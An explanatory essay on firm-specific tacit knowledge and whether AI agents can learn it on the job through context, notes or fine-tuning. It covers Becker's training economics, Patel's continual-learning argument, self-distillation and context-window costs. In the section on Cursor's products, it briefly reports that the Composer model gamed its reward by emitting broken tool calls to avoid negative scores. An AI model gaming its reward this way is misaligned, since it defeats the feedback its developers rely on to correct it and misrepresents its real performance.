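# Firm-specific tacit knowledge and whether AI agents can acquire it on the job

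## Firm-specific knowledge, tacit knowledge and the ways an AI agent can store either

Firm-specific tacit knowledge is what workers know about their employer that nobody has written down and that would be worth little to another employer. Economists have long used the idea of firm-specific knowledge to explain wages, training and why people stay in their jobs. The idea now applies to AI too, because companies give office work to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent may start work at a firm with extensive knowledge of accounting but almost none of the firm itself.

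A clerk in her third year in a manufacturer's accounts payable office might know that one supplier bills every order twice, and that its bookkeeper will cancel the duplicate if she rings before the end of the month. She might also know that everybody ignores the rule requiring a purchase order for each invoice when the courier company bills them, and that the finance director signs large invoices but his deputy, who dislikes email, decides whether to approve them. She might have learned that moving the weekly payment run from Thursday to Friday, which anyone can do in the software settings, breaks a report that the treasury team needs that night. A newcomer with better qualifications would know none of this on the first day.

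That clerk is invented, but *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes a real one working with her supervisor in the accounting office of a large corporation. The official procedure had seven steps. Roughly, staff matched the purchase order, the record of goods received and the supplier's invoice, checked the prices and tax, paid, and filed the documents. Then a past-due invoice arrived for two items from an order of eight, and the original purchase order was missing. All eight items had been received, but the paid file held invoices for only two of them, and the supplier said the late bill was the last. The clerk and her supervisor searched the file of past payments and a pile of problem cases. Eventually the clerk noticed that one of the paid invoices was the second page of two, and that the tax on it did not match the goods it listed. The lost first page must have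 covered the four items still unexplained. Her supervisor told her to phone the supplier and offer to pay the late bill in return for a copy of that page.

Some of the knowledge the clerk used, such as how to read an invoice closely and check the tax, would be useful in any accounts office. She also used knowledge specific to this office, such as where the problem pile was, whom to ring at the supplier, and how far the office would let a payment proceed before its paperwork was complete. Suchman offered the episode only as suggestive, and one episode cannot show how often routine work happens this way.

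### General and firm-specific human capital

The standard distinction between general and specific training comes from Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), where human capital means the skills and knowledge that people acquire at a cost and that raise their later income. General training makes a worker more productive at many firms. For example, an army-trained machinist can use the skill in steel or aircraft plants. Specific training raises productivity more at the firm that provides it than elsewhere, and in the pure case it has no value elsewhere. Becker treated most on-the-job training as a mixture of the two and counted the effort of familiarising new employees with the organisation as specific.

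The distinction determines who pays for training. Suppose, ignoring interest, that an untrained clerk produces $40,000 a year at any firm. Training her costs $20,000 in her first year, including her lost output and her colleagues' time, and she then produces $50,000 a year for two years. If the training is general, she would be worth $50,000 a year to every firm, and competition would push her wage up to that amount. An employer who had paid for the training could not recover the cost, so she pays for it herself by accepting a wage of $20,000 in the first year.

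If the training is specific, she is worth $50,000 a year to her present employer but still only $40,000 to any other firm, which would offer her no more than that. If the employer pays the whole cost and keeps the whole gain, her wage stays at $40,000 and she loses nothing by leaving, but the firm loses $20,000 if she leaves after a year. If she pays the whole cost and keeps the whole gain, she earns $20,000 in the first year and $50,000 a year after that. The firm then loses nothing by dismissing her, and she bears the loss. Becker's solution was for them to share both the cost and the return. With equal shares, she earns $30,000 in the first year and $45,000 a year after that. Both sides then lose if they part, because her later wage is $5,000 more than any other firm would offer and $5,000 less than she produces.

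In Becker's notation the first-year wage is

W₀ = MP′ − (1 − a)C

where MP′ is what she could have produced that year without the training, C is the cost of the training, and a is the fraction of the return that the firm collects. Here that gives 40,000 − ½ × 20,000 = 30,000. With a = 0 the formula describes general training, which the worker pays for alone. Becker did not fix a at one half. It depends on how readily workers quit when wages fall short and how readily firms lay people off when profits do, and also on the cost of funds and each side's attitude to risk.

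Two consequences matter for measuring local knowledge. First, firms keep people who have it. If a slump cuts the value of each worker's output to $46,000, the clerk still produces more than her $45,000 wage, while a generally trained colleague paid $50,000 produces less than his. Second, wages reflect only part of the knowledge's value. The clerk's pay exceeds her outside offers by only $5,000, but the firm would lose $10,000 a year in output if she left. In a passage that Becker quotes, Alfred Marshall had already described a more extreme case, a head clerk whose departure might cost the business several times his salary, although he could probably not get half that salary elsewhere. Marshall thought such a clerk's pay was theoretically arbitrary and settled by bargaining. Becker replied that Marshall had ignored the effect of wages on turnover.

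Whether knowledge is firm-specific also depends on the labour market around the firm. Becker observed that in an isolated town with one employer, all training is specific to that employer, whatever its content.

### Tacit knowledge

Becker's distinction does not depend on whether the knowledge has been written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi took up that question in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), beginning with skills. A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to say how, and may have an entirely wrong idea of how he does it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on it. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on the muscular acts that make it up, and he rides worse if he attends to those acts instead. Recognition works in the same way. We know a friend at a glance, though any description of the friend would fit millions of other people.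 Medical students can read about symptoms in a textbook, but they learn to diagnose at the bedside. In a later book, *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued 2009), Polanyi summarized the idea in its best-known form, "we can know more than we can tell".

Tacit knowledge need not stay unspoken. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill and that this can help in training. But he held that the analysis is always incomplete, because learners still have to discover the knack of putting the pieces together, and no instruction can do this for them. The economist Enrique Ide draws on the same tradition in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026). He contrasts tacit knowledge with codifiable knowledge, the rules and procedures that manuals and databases can carry, and adds that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret a manual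 and adapt it to a real case. Suchman's clerk, with her seven steps and missing page, is a fair example.

The invented clerk has unwritten knowledge of both sorts, and people call both "tacit". Nobody has recorded that the deputy approves the large invoices, but the clerk could explain it in one sentence to a colleague who asked. She may be unable to explain why a certain invoice looks wrong to her, and that knowledge may be visible only in the record of which invoices she has stopped.

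Friedrich Hayek pointed out that such knowledge also goes unrecorded because it is scattered among many people and soon out of date, as when the clerk knows that a supplier's bookkeeper is away this week. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) describes "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine is standing half idle, that someone's skill could be put to better use, or that there is surplus stock to draw on when deliveries fail. Much of this knowledge is easy to put into words. Hayek also remarked on how much of their working lives people spend learning particular jobs after their theoretical training is over. He was arguing against central economic planning. Statistics cannot convey this kind of knowledge to a central authority, he argued, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality,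 and a decision may depend on those differences. Planners must therefore leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

"Specific" and "tacit" are thus different properties, and a piece of knowledge can have either without the other.

| | Codified (someone has written it down) | Tacit (no one has put it into words) |
|---|---|---|
| **General** (useful at other employers) | The rules of sales tax | A surgeon's touch |
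| **Firm-specific** (useful only here) | The firm's price list | The clerk's sense of which late invoices mean trouble |

The surgeon belongs in the top row only with reservations. Mourot (2024), in *Should Top Surgeons Practice at Top Hospitals?*, studied 2,911 American heart surgeons who performed bypass operations at 1,167 hospitals, many of them at more than one hospital in the same year. Surgeons with high survival rates tended to have them wherever they operated. Surgeons with low survival rates did much better at the better hospitals, which Mourot links to those hospitals' skill at rescuing patients from complications. Mourot also cites earlier work by Huckman and Pisano, who found that a surgeon's results at a hospital correlated with the number of operations the surgeon did there, not with the number done elsewhere. The best surgeons' manual skill therefore seems largely portable,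 but the evidence on other surgeons is mixed.

Economists' measures capture specificity and tacitness unevenly. Returns to tenure, the rise in wages or productivity that comes from staying with one employer, bear on specificity, whether or not the knowledge is written down. The share of a job that a newcomer could learn from the firm's documents bears on tacitness. Onboarding time, the time a new hire takes to become fully productive, mixes the two, since the newcomer has to learn written facts such as the price list and unwritten ones such as the deputy's moods. Measures of how hard people are to replace are even more mixed. Simon Jäger's study of unexpected deaths among workers, which he summarised in *How Substitutable Are Workers?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, picks up firm-specific knowledge together with specialised skill and a shortage of suitable candidates nearby.

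### Where an AI agent can keep what it learns

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness gives the model a task, carries out the actions it requests (opening a file, sending an email, posting a payment), feeds back the results and repeats the cycle until the task is done. Anything the agent learns during the task can be stored in one of three places.

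The most immediate place an agent can store knowledge is the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent that reads an email thread about the courier's invoices can apply what it has read for as long as the thread remains in the window. Models pick up new patterns this way without any change to the model itself. When the harness starts a new task with an empty window, the agent loses what it learned unless the harness has saved it somewhere.

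Persistent memory consists of the notes, files and written procedures that the harness saves from one task to the next. For example, the agent might record that courier invoices carry no purchase order and that the deputy approves them. When the next courier invoice arrives, the harness has to find that note and put it back into the context window, because the model can't use it otherwise.

The last place an agent can store this knowledge is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed in use. A firm could train the model further on several years of its clerks' decisions (fine-tuning), and the model would then tend to decide as the clerks did without reading any notes. The risk is that new training can overwrite abilities the model learned earlier, a failure called catastrophic forgetting that researchers reported in neural networks in 1989.

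A single rule covers these possibilities. The CLE Team set it out in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of continual learning, which means getting better over time from one's own experience while keeping what one learned before:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for the state the agent keeps outside them, such as its notes and procedures. The term e is the experience available at step n, including the agent's actions, their results and any feedback. U is whatever procedure turns that experience into a change in the weights, the stored state or both. If the weights stay fixed, the rule reduces to (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), which is the same model with different notes. The context window has no separate term because it only holds the notes and new experience while the model uses them, and nothing in it lasts by itself.

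Some of the knowledge in the table's four cells would be easier to store in these places than the rest. A price list can go straight into a file. So can unwritten facts that someone could state, such as who really approves the large invoices, once the agent has come across them. The clerk's sense of trouble is harder to store. An agent could store past cases and look up similar ones, or a firm could train the weights on them. Either method can work without anyone stating a rule, and Ide says that learning from examples separates AI from earlier machines. But the firm needs to have recorded the cases, including whatever the clerk noticed.

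In Becker's account, a clerk and her employer share the cost of firm-specific training because she can quit and the employer can dismiss her. An AI agent cannot leave for a better offer, and a firm that owns the agent's notes can copy them to other agents, so the firm would pay the whole cost of training and keep the whole return. If the learning is instead stored in the weights of a model that an outside company controls, the firm may lose it when it changes supplier.

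People disagree about whether an agent can learn what a third-year clerk knows well enough, and soon enough, for a firm to replace her. One view is that agents cannot replace such workers until they can learn on the job as people do, improving steadily with practice. Another is that agents don't need this ability, because reading the firm's records, keeping notes and some fine-tuning will give them enough of the clerk's knowledge. A third is that experienced workers hold the important knowledge and it has to come from them, so much depends on whether they stay and are willing to share it.

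## The view that agents cannot replace workers until they learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is the best-known advocate of this view. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy his transcripts, choose clips for social media and help him draft essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he said they fell short because they did not improve. A model might start out better than the average person at a task, but months of his corrections made it no better, so he still hired a person to rewrite the transcripts.

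Patel argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less. His editors became extremely good without anyone designing exercises for them, by noticing small things and thinking hard about what the audience liked. He has since said that a new employee takes six months or more to become worth the cost, though he presents this as common opinion and gives no data.

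A model can do something similar within one session. When Patel drafts an essay with one, its early suggestions are bad. He rewrites a paragraph and shows the model his version, and its next suggestion is good. When the session ends, the model loses what it learned about his style.

Patel argues that keeping notes is not enough for a model to learn on the job. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he repeated an analogy to a music school where a beginner tries the saxophone once, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another beginner, who does the same. No student will play well at the first attempt, however long the line, because reading the notes does not give them practice. He also gave an example from his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which replaces a long session with a summary when the context window fills up. Afterwards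 it would often undo an improvement that Patel had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

Another remedy is to train the model on a firm's tasks before it starts work there. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that this would not pay, because every job contains many small tasks that are specific to the workplace and change from day to day. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the difficulty, which was that the lab would need one training pipeline for the way it prepares its slides and another for its next small task. In Becker's terms,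 an AI company can spread the cost of general training, such as lessons in Excel, over all its customers, but training in one lab's habits has only one buyer.

In 2026, Patel described a further obstacle in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. AI companies improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task and requires many attempts. This suits coding, because a thousand copies of a model can try the same problem on identical copies of the software. Nobody can rerun a court case or a company's first year this way, and the outcome may take months.

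### Who shares the view

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that Patel was right to press for continual learning. Sutskever thought the phrase "artificial general intelligence" had misled people because it suggests a finished system that can already do every job. No person can do that, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. His company might therefore release something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and ignorant, which would learn to be a programmer or a doctor through trial and error on the job. He said the difficulty is that models generalize dramatically worse than people. Evolution may have prepared people to see and walk, but hardly to do mathematics or write code. Because people learn those skills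 quickly too, he suspected that they have a better way of learning.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world.

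Others think the problem is real but smaller. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Patel has moved partly towards their view. In June 2025 he saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into current models, but a year later he listed several ways that he thought ought to work.

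### Learning in context and learning in the weights

Patel bases his claim that learning must reach the weights on a trade-off between examples and memory. Learning inside the context window takes very few examples, and a single corrected paragraph was enough in his essay sessions, but it uses a lot of memory. Training the weights stores what the model learns compactly but needs an enormous number of examples. Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as efficient as people in their use of examples.

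He illustrates the memory side with Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. For each token a model reads, it computes a set of numbers that it will consult when it handles later tokens. Engineers call this store the KV cache, for "keys" and "values". Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer keeps 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value, at two bytes a number:

80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB per token

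Meta trained the same model on about 15 trillion tokens. Its weights take 16 bits each, so training left behind

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Since 320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, the model stores some 35 million times more per token in context than in training, as Patel says. The cache would outgrow the model's weights, which occupy 140 GB, after about 430,000 tokens. A worker's first six months of email, documents and conversations could contain many times that number of tokens.

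The arithmetic is right but supports less than it seems to, because the 0.075 bits per token is an average over a vast body of text. If a firm trained the same model on an archive of ten million tokens, the weights would have about 112,000 bits of room for each token. That is ample space for the firm's knowledge, but the firm has few examples to train on. The cache is a working copy. The text behind it takes a few bytes per token on disk, and the harness can reload the relevant passages when it needs them. Patel also accepts that engineers are finding ways to shrink the cache. His other reason for preferring the weights is that people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, and he points to people with extraordinary recall who struggle with abstraction.

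### From a session to the weights

Several groups have proposed on-policy self-distillation as a way around the trade-off. In ordinary distillation, engineers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is extra text in its context window. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher an expert's worked example. Patel would give it everything an agent had built up over a long session.

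Take the courier invoice from the invented clerk's office. The student sees an invoice with no purchase order. The teacher sees the same invoice and also a record of how the clerk dealt with it. The student writes an answer, and the method then checks, token by token, how likely the teacher would have been to write the same thing at that point. Suppose that when the student comes to its decision it gives "hold" a probability of 60% and "pay" 20%, while the teacher, with the record in view, gives "hold" 5% and "pay" 90%. Each token earns a reward equal to

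log (teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

which is −2.5 for "hold" and +1.5 for "pay". Training then shifts the weights so that the student writes "pay" more often. After enough invoices it should pay the courier without having the record in front of it. Formally, the method minimizes

L(θ) = E[ log π_θ(y | x) − log π(y | x, c) ]

where x is the task, c is the extra text, π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the average runs over answers y that the student itself writes. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a version with the two distributions swapped worked better in practice.

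"On-policy" means that the model trains on its own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the expert's text, which pulls it further from its previous behavior and makes it forget more. In one test, fine-tuning moved the model 1.26 units of divergence from its starting point, while the teacher with the example in view was 0.68 away. Patel likes self-distillation because he thinks it extracts only what helps with the work. He points out that people do not get better at a job by memorizing a transcript of every day. The method also needs no outside grader.

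The results are encouraging on a small scale. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, then on choosing software tools, then on medical reasoning, and it kept its earlier skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning eroded them. A seven-billion-parameter model chose the right tool call for 42% of requests unaided and for 100% when it had a demonstration for the request in its context. The 100% is the score of the teacher, which could see an expert's answer to that same request, and the student does not have that help. The skills were also general ones with ready-made sets of examples, very different from the disorganized experience an agent would gather from a week of its own work in an office.

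Self-distillation can pass on only what the model was able to learn from its context. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) represents this in a small mathematical model as "context strength", which runs from zero to one. At zero, the extra text gives the teacher no initial advantage over the student. A model that reads a year of the clerk's decisions and still can't tell which late invoices mean trouble will therefore have nothing to distil. The same weights also serve every task, so training on courier invoices can change how the model treats other invoices, and the effect grows as the inputs become more alike. Plain self-distillation does little to limit this. *iSDFT* (2026) calls the method a "maximum-plasticity choice" because it treats the teacher's answer as the complete solution at every step.

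### Products that already learn from use

Some commercial models do update their weights from daily work. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Cursor says that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The company also says that it trains Tab on which suggestions users accept or reject, and that it releases new versions throughout the day. In September 2025 it reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

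Patel regards Tab as an exception that supports his argument. Every user teaches it the same thing, which edits programmers accept, and the feedback arrives within seconds. A clerk who handles 100 invoices a day would need about 16,000 working years to produce as many examples as Tab collects in a day. No single firm can supply that much feedback on its own ways of working.

Cursor has extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent, which does longer tasks. According to daily.dev, the company turns billions of tokens of real use into reward signals and releases a new version every five hours. The gains were modest. For example, programmers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also learned to game the reward, at one stage emitting broken tool calls to avoid negative scores. Cursor plans to adapt the model to particular organizations but has not yet done so. It does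 use self-distillation for Composer 2.5, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains, but the extra text given to the teacher is a hint about the behaviour Cursor wants.

A model that could learn from one firm might still be expensive to run for that firm alone. In his August 2026 essay, Patel estimated that a large model runs efficiently only when it generates more than about 2,400 texts at once. A big company could reach that volume with its own set of weights, but a lone user might need over a hundred times as much computing per task. This inefficiency largely disappears if the firm's knowledge fits in a small add-on to a shared model, as in low-rank adaptation, rather than requiring changes to all the weights.

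### What the view predicts

If the view is right, agents will take over many tasks but few whole jobs until they can learn at work, and then their value will jump. Patel wrote in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. That December he expected the labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he thought the human-level version would take another 5 to 10 years. Sutskever's range was 5 to 20 years. A co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replying to Patel's first essay, put even odds on the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up AI research.

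By June 2026 Patel was suggesting that at the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up, and have what it learned distilled into the model's weights. That would still be only an early form of the ability. Douglas's date has nearly passed, and in September 2026 researchers still described the problem as unsolved. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked what technical failure might keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra named the combination of poor generalization and unsolved continual learning, though he thought that outcome unlikely.

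Patel also predicts that firms will find it costly to change suppliers. Replacing a model that has learned how a company works would be like dismissing an employee with months of context, so the supplier could charge more. Much of the return on firm-specific training could then go to the company that owns the weights.

### Where the argument is weakest

The saxophone analogy does not fully support Patel's view. His students are all beginners, while an agent starting in an accounts office already knows accounting. The agent is more like a professional saxophonist joining a new band, who can learn a good deal from a page about the set list. An agent could learn from such a page that the deputy approves large invoices, but it could not learn the clerk's feel for a suspicious invoice. The analogy therefore holds for the tacit part of the clerk's job, but Patel does not estimate how large that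 part is. The Claude Code episode is also weak support, because the summary lacked a reason that one more sentence could have supplied.

Much of the original evidence also comes from one podcast's workflow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his reply to the first essay, thought Patel's hundred hours were very little compared with the effort and tools one could apply. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would have solved Patel's problem, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature. He added that most useful tasks had other bottlenecks. In mid-2025, agents could not match programmers who had only three hours for a job, which is too little time to learn much at work. He agreed that models learn from far more examples than people need and judge their own work less reliably, but saw both as differences of degree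 that were shrinking.

The claim that nobody can train a model for each firm in advance depends on how much the training costs to build. The macrophage pipeline is uneconomic if engineers have to build it, but much less so if an agent can build it overnight. In June 2025 Patel thought it sounded "really hard" for a model to set up its own practice problems. A year later he proposed something close to that, called "dreaming", in which a model would build a simulation of its workplace and practice there. He cites EfficientZero, which would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours, because it plays dozens of imagined steps for every real one. He admits that simulating a company is far harder.

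AI companies are also betting that enough varied training will teach models to learn whatever they need within a session, which would reduce the need to change their weights. Patel calls it an open question whether this will work. He cites Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones as evidence against it, but concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark. If models can't learn well within a session, self-distillation will also work less well, because the teacher model must first learn from the session.

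Patel's short-term caution and long-term optimism also rest on different kinds of knowledge. He expects explosive gains once agents learn at work because copies of a model can pool what they learn, so that one AI is in effect learning every job at once. But the knowledge he says agents now lack is specific to each company, and so by definition worth little to a copy working elsewhere. Pooling would spread general skills, such as how consultants structure a project, but each new firm would still have to teach the agent its own ways. How long that took would depend on how many examples the agent needed.

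## The view that reading, notes and fine-tuning are enough

An agent that can read about a firm's ways might not need many examples of them. Some people therefore think that current methods, or modest extensions of them, will soon give agents most of the local knowledge they need. Some argue that agents mostly fail for reasons unrelated to learning on the job, and some that long context windows, good notes and thorough documentation can substitute for memory. Others would fine-tune a model for each trade or firm, or expect algorithms that learn from as few examples as a person does. Each claim could be true even if the others are false, and some people who make one reject another.

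### Whether something else is holding agents back

In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt said that when agents failed at three-hour programming jobs, it was because they got confused and were bad at acting as agents. One reader objected that such tests suit a worker with no memory, because they require only a small amount of information. Someone may fix a bug in a large product in an hour, but only because she already knows the product.

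Greenblatt argued that other weaknesses hold agents back before a lack of learning on the job does. He agreed that such learning is very useful, and he doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. As agents overcome their other weaknesses, a lack of learning will account for more of their remaining failures, so his argument will weaken.

Amodei offered coding as evidence when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He said that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code themselves and that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage because the codebase already serves as an external memory. Amodei thought this supported his own case, because a new engineer might take six months to understand a codebase, while the model does so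 by reading it. Both points are fair, but they settle the question only for jobs that leave a record as complete as a codebase, unlike the job of Suchman's clerk, whose file was missing a page.

Patel also cited a study in which experienced developers working on software they knew well felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. He estimated that coding models were speeding up its work by 15–20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier, though his company sells these models and has an interest in a high estimate.

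Amodei described how an AI might learn to edit Patel's videos, a job further from code. It would watch the earlier interviews, read what people said about them online, study the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He said this depended partly on whether models could learn to operate a computer reliably. Their scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter. His plan also depends on people answering the questions.

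He has also argued that AI would transform the economy even if it never learned anything after training. In a 2025 interview (The Singju Post, 2025), he imagined ten million Nobel-level biologists who could not take in new information, and said they would still make many breakthroughs. But biology is the same in every laboratory, while accounts payable offices differ, so the thought experiment is better evidence that general knowledge is valuable than that AI can do without firm-specific knowledge.

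### Notes and documents in place of memory

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post from early 2026, contains the fullest proposal for memory outside the weights. The proposal is "prosaic" because it needs no theoretical breakthrough. An agent does a task with everything relevant in its context window, then writes short memories and detailed documentation. Every later copy starts with the memories in its window, such as a note that the company prefers to communicate in German. The documentation records what the agent did and learned, and stays on disk until a later copy looks it up. In the invented clerk's office, the note about courier invoices would be a memory, and a long file on each supplier would be documentation.

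Harnesses already do this, though not very well. The author says this is because the notes are hard to write. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, by separating what it read during the task from what it learned in training, and then write this down in as few words as possible. Reading the notes sensibly also takes skill. In the author's trials, Kimi K2.5 always managed to mention an irrelevant note about apples, while Claude ignored it.

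The author would train both skills by reinforcement learning. The model writes notes after one task, and a fresh copy attempts another task with those notes in view. The reward depends on both results, minus a penalty for long notes. The author guesses that the next task should be a similar one 89% of the time, an unrelated one 10% of the time and the identical one 1% of the time. The unrelated tasks teach the model when to ignore its notes. The author had not run this experiment.

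Commenters objected that looking something up is different from being good at it. One said that a model can read the rules of chess and play, but that no model becomes a world-class player by reading about as many games as a great player has studied. The author replied that Claude can learn an invented game from its rules and a few examples, and should improve if it writes down its mistakes and why it made them. The commenter accepted that Claude could learn the game but doubted that this would lead to mastery, because some skills cannot usefully be written down. The clerk's sense of which late invoices mean trouble is another example. Nobody in the exchange had evidence on how much of an ordinary job is like chess in this way.

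Notes are easier than weights to pass on to a new model, which can read what its predecessor wrote on its first day and improve it. A firm that keeps its agents' knowledge in plain text could also give it to another supplier's model, which would weaken the lock-in that Patel predicts.

### Fitting six months into a context window

Amodei told Patel that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. The six months that Patel allows a new employee can be measured in the same way. Suppose that people talk within the newcomer's hearing at 150 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 125 working days:

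150 × 60 × 8 × 125 = 9,000,000 words ≈ 12,000,000 tokens

If three words take the usual four tokens, one day comes to 96,000 tokens, so a window of one million tokens holds about ten days.

The figure is too high for speech, because no office has eight hours of unbroken talk, but it leaves out everything the newcomer sees. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* counts 250 tokens per screenshot and two screenshots per second. At that rate, a million tokens lasts about half an hour, and six months of working days would take 1.8 billion tokens, 150 times the figure for talk.

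The total also leaves out workers' unspoken thoughts. Epoch AI's own estimate for text and speech is about 100,000 tokens a day, close to the figure above, but some 60,000 of these are the worker's thoughts, counted as if she spoke them at 125 words a minute for six hours, and offices do not record them. When the clerk stops a suspicious invoice, the record shows that she stopped it but not why she was suspicious.

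Summaries shrink the total enormously:

| What the agent keeps | Tokens per day | Tokens over 125 days | Days that fit in one million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, two a second | 14,400,000 | 1.8 billion | 0.07 |
| Everything said | 96,000 | 12 million | 10 |
| Long daily notes | 10,000 | 1.25 million | 100 |
| Short daily notes | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000 |

*Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the two rates for notes and reserves half the context window for the current task. Long notes would fill the other half in 50 days, by which time the author expects a new model that could compress them and might have a longer window. Short notes would take 500 days to fill the same space.

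At the shorter rate the agent keeps about one token in a hundred, and the hard part is choosing which one. To note that the clerk's payment run must stay on Thursday, an agent would have to realise, in a week when nothing went wrong, that the day mattered. It may still be able to find the answer in the documents on disk, if it thinks to look and can find the right page among a real company's files.

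The leading companies now offer context windows of about a million tokens. Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 all have windows of that size, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) gives 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's model, with up to 922,000 for input. Two smaller companies have announced or sold larger windows. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced one of four million tokens on 2 December. Refiant has sold access to one of ten million since July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026). Refiant's window would hold 104 of the 125 days of talk.

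Context windows at the leading companies have grown more slowly than the optimists expected. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's current model, Epoch AI estimated that context windows were growing 30-fold a year, but that model already had a window of a million tokens. Amodei said in 2025 that nothing in machine learning prevented a window of 100 million words, enough for eleven such onboarding periods. Anthropic's windows are still less than a hundredth of that size.

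Cost is one reason. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window because it was expensive to run. At the prices TrustList lists, having GPT-6.2 Astra read a full window costs about $15 the first time and about 74 cents each time it rereads it while OpenAI keeps a processed copy. Rereading a full window for each of the clerk's 100 daily invoices would therefore cost about $74 a day, plus charges for storing the copy and writing the answers. That is affordable if the agent replaces the clerk, but high if it does only part of her job.

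### What happens as the window fills

Models get worse at using their context as it grows. SiliconANGLE reports that most leading models handle no more than a few hundred thousand tokens before performance drops, and that models tend to keep track of the beginning and end of a long input but lose material in the middle. Epoch AI reports that on Vending-Bench, where a model runs a small vending machine business, models also sometimes went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. In long conversations, models can dwell on earlier mistakes, and users give up and open a new chat. An agent that keeps its knowledge of the firm in its context window would lose that knowledge in a new chat.

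When Patel raised this, Amodei answered that a model may decline in this way if a company trains it on short contexts and then serves it on long ones. He regards longer training contexts, and the memory needed to serve them, as engineering problems. Patel wondered whether training on longer texts would mean using fewer of them for the same amount of computing, but moved on before Amodei could reply.

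Savant is some evidence for Amodei's answer. Subquadratic trained it directly on sequences of several million tokens, using a method whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. With four million tokens in its window, Savant scored 92.6% on RULER, which tests finding and combining information in long texts. On Fin-RATE, which tests financial work, it scored 52.2%, against 64.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose window is a quarter of the size. The gap may reflect Savant's general ability, since Subquadratic designed it to be cheap, but for now a firm has to give up some skill to get the longer window.

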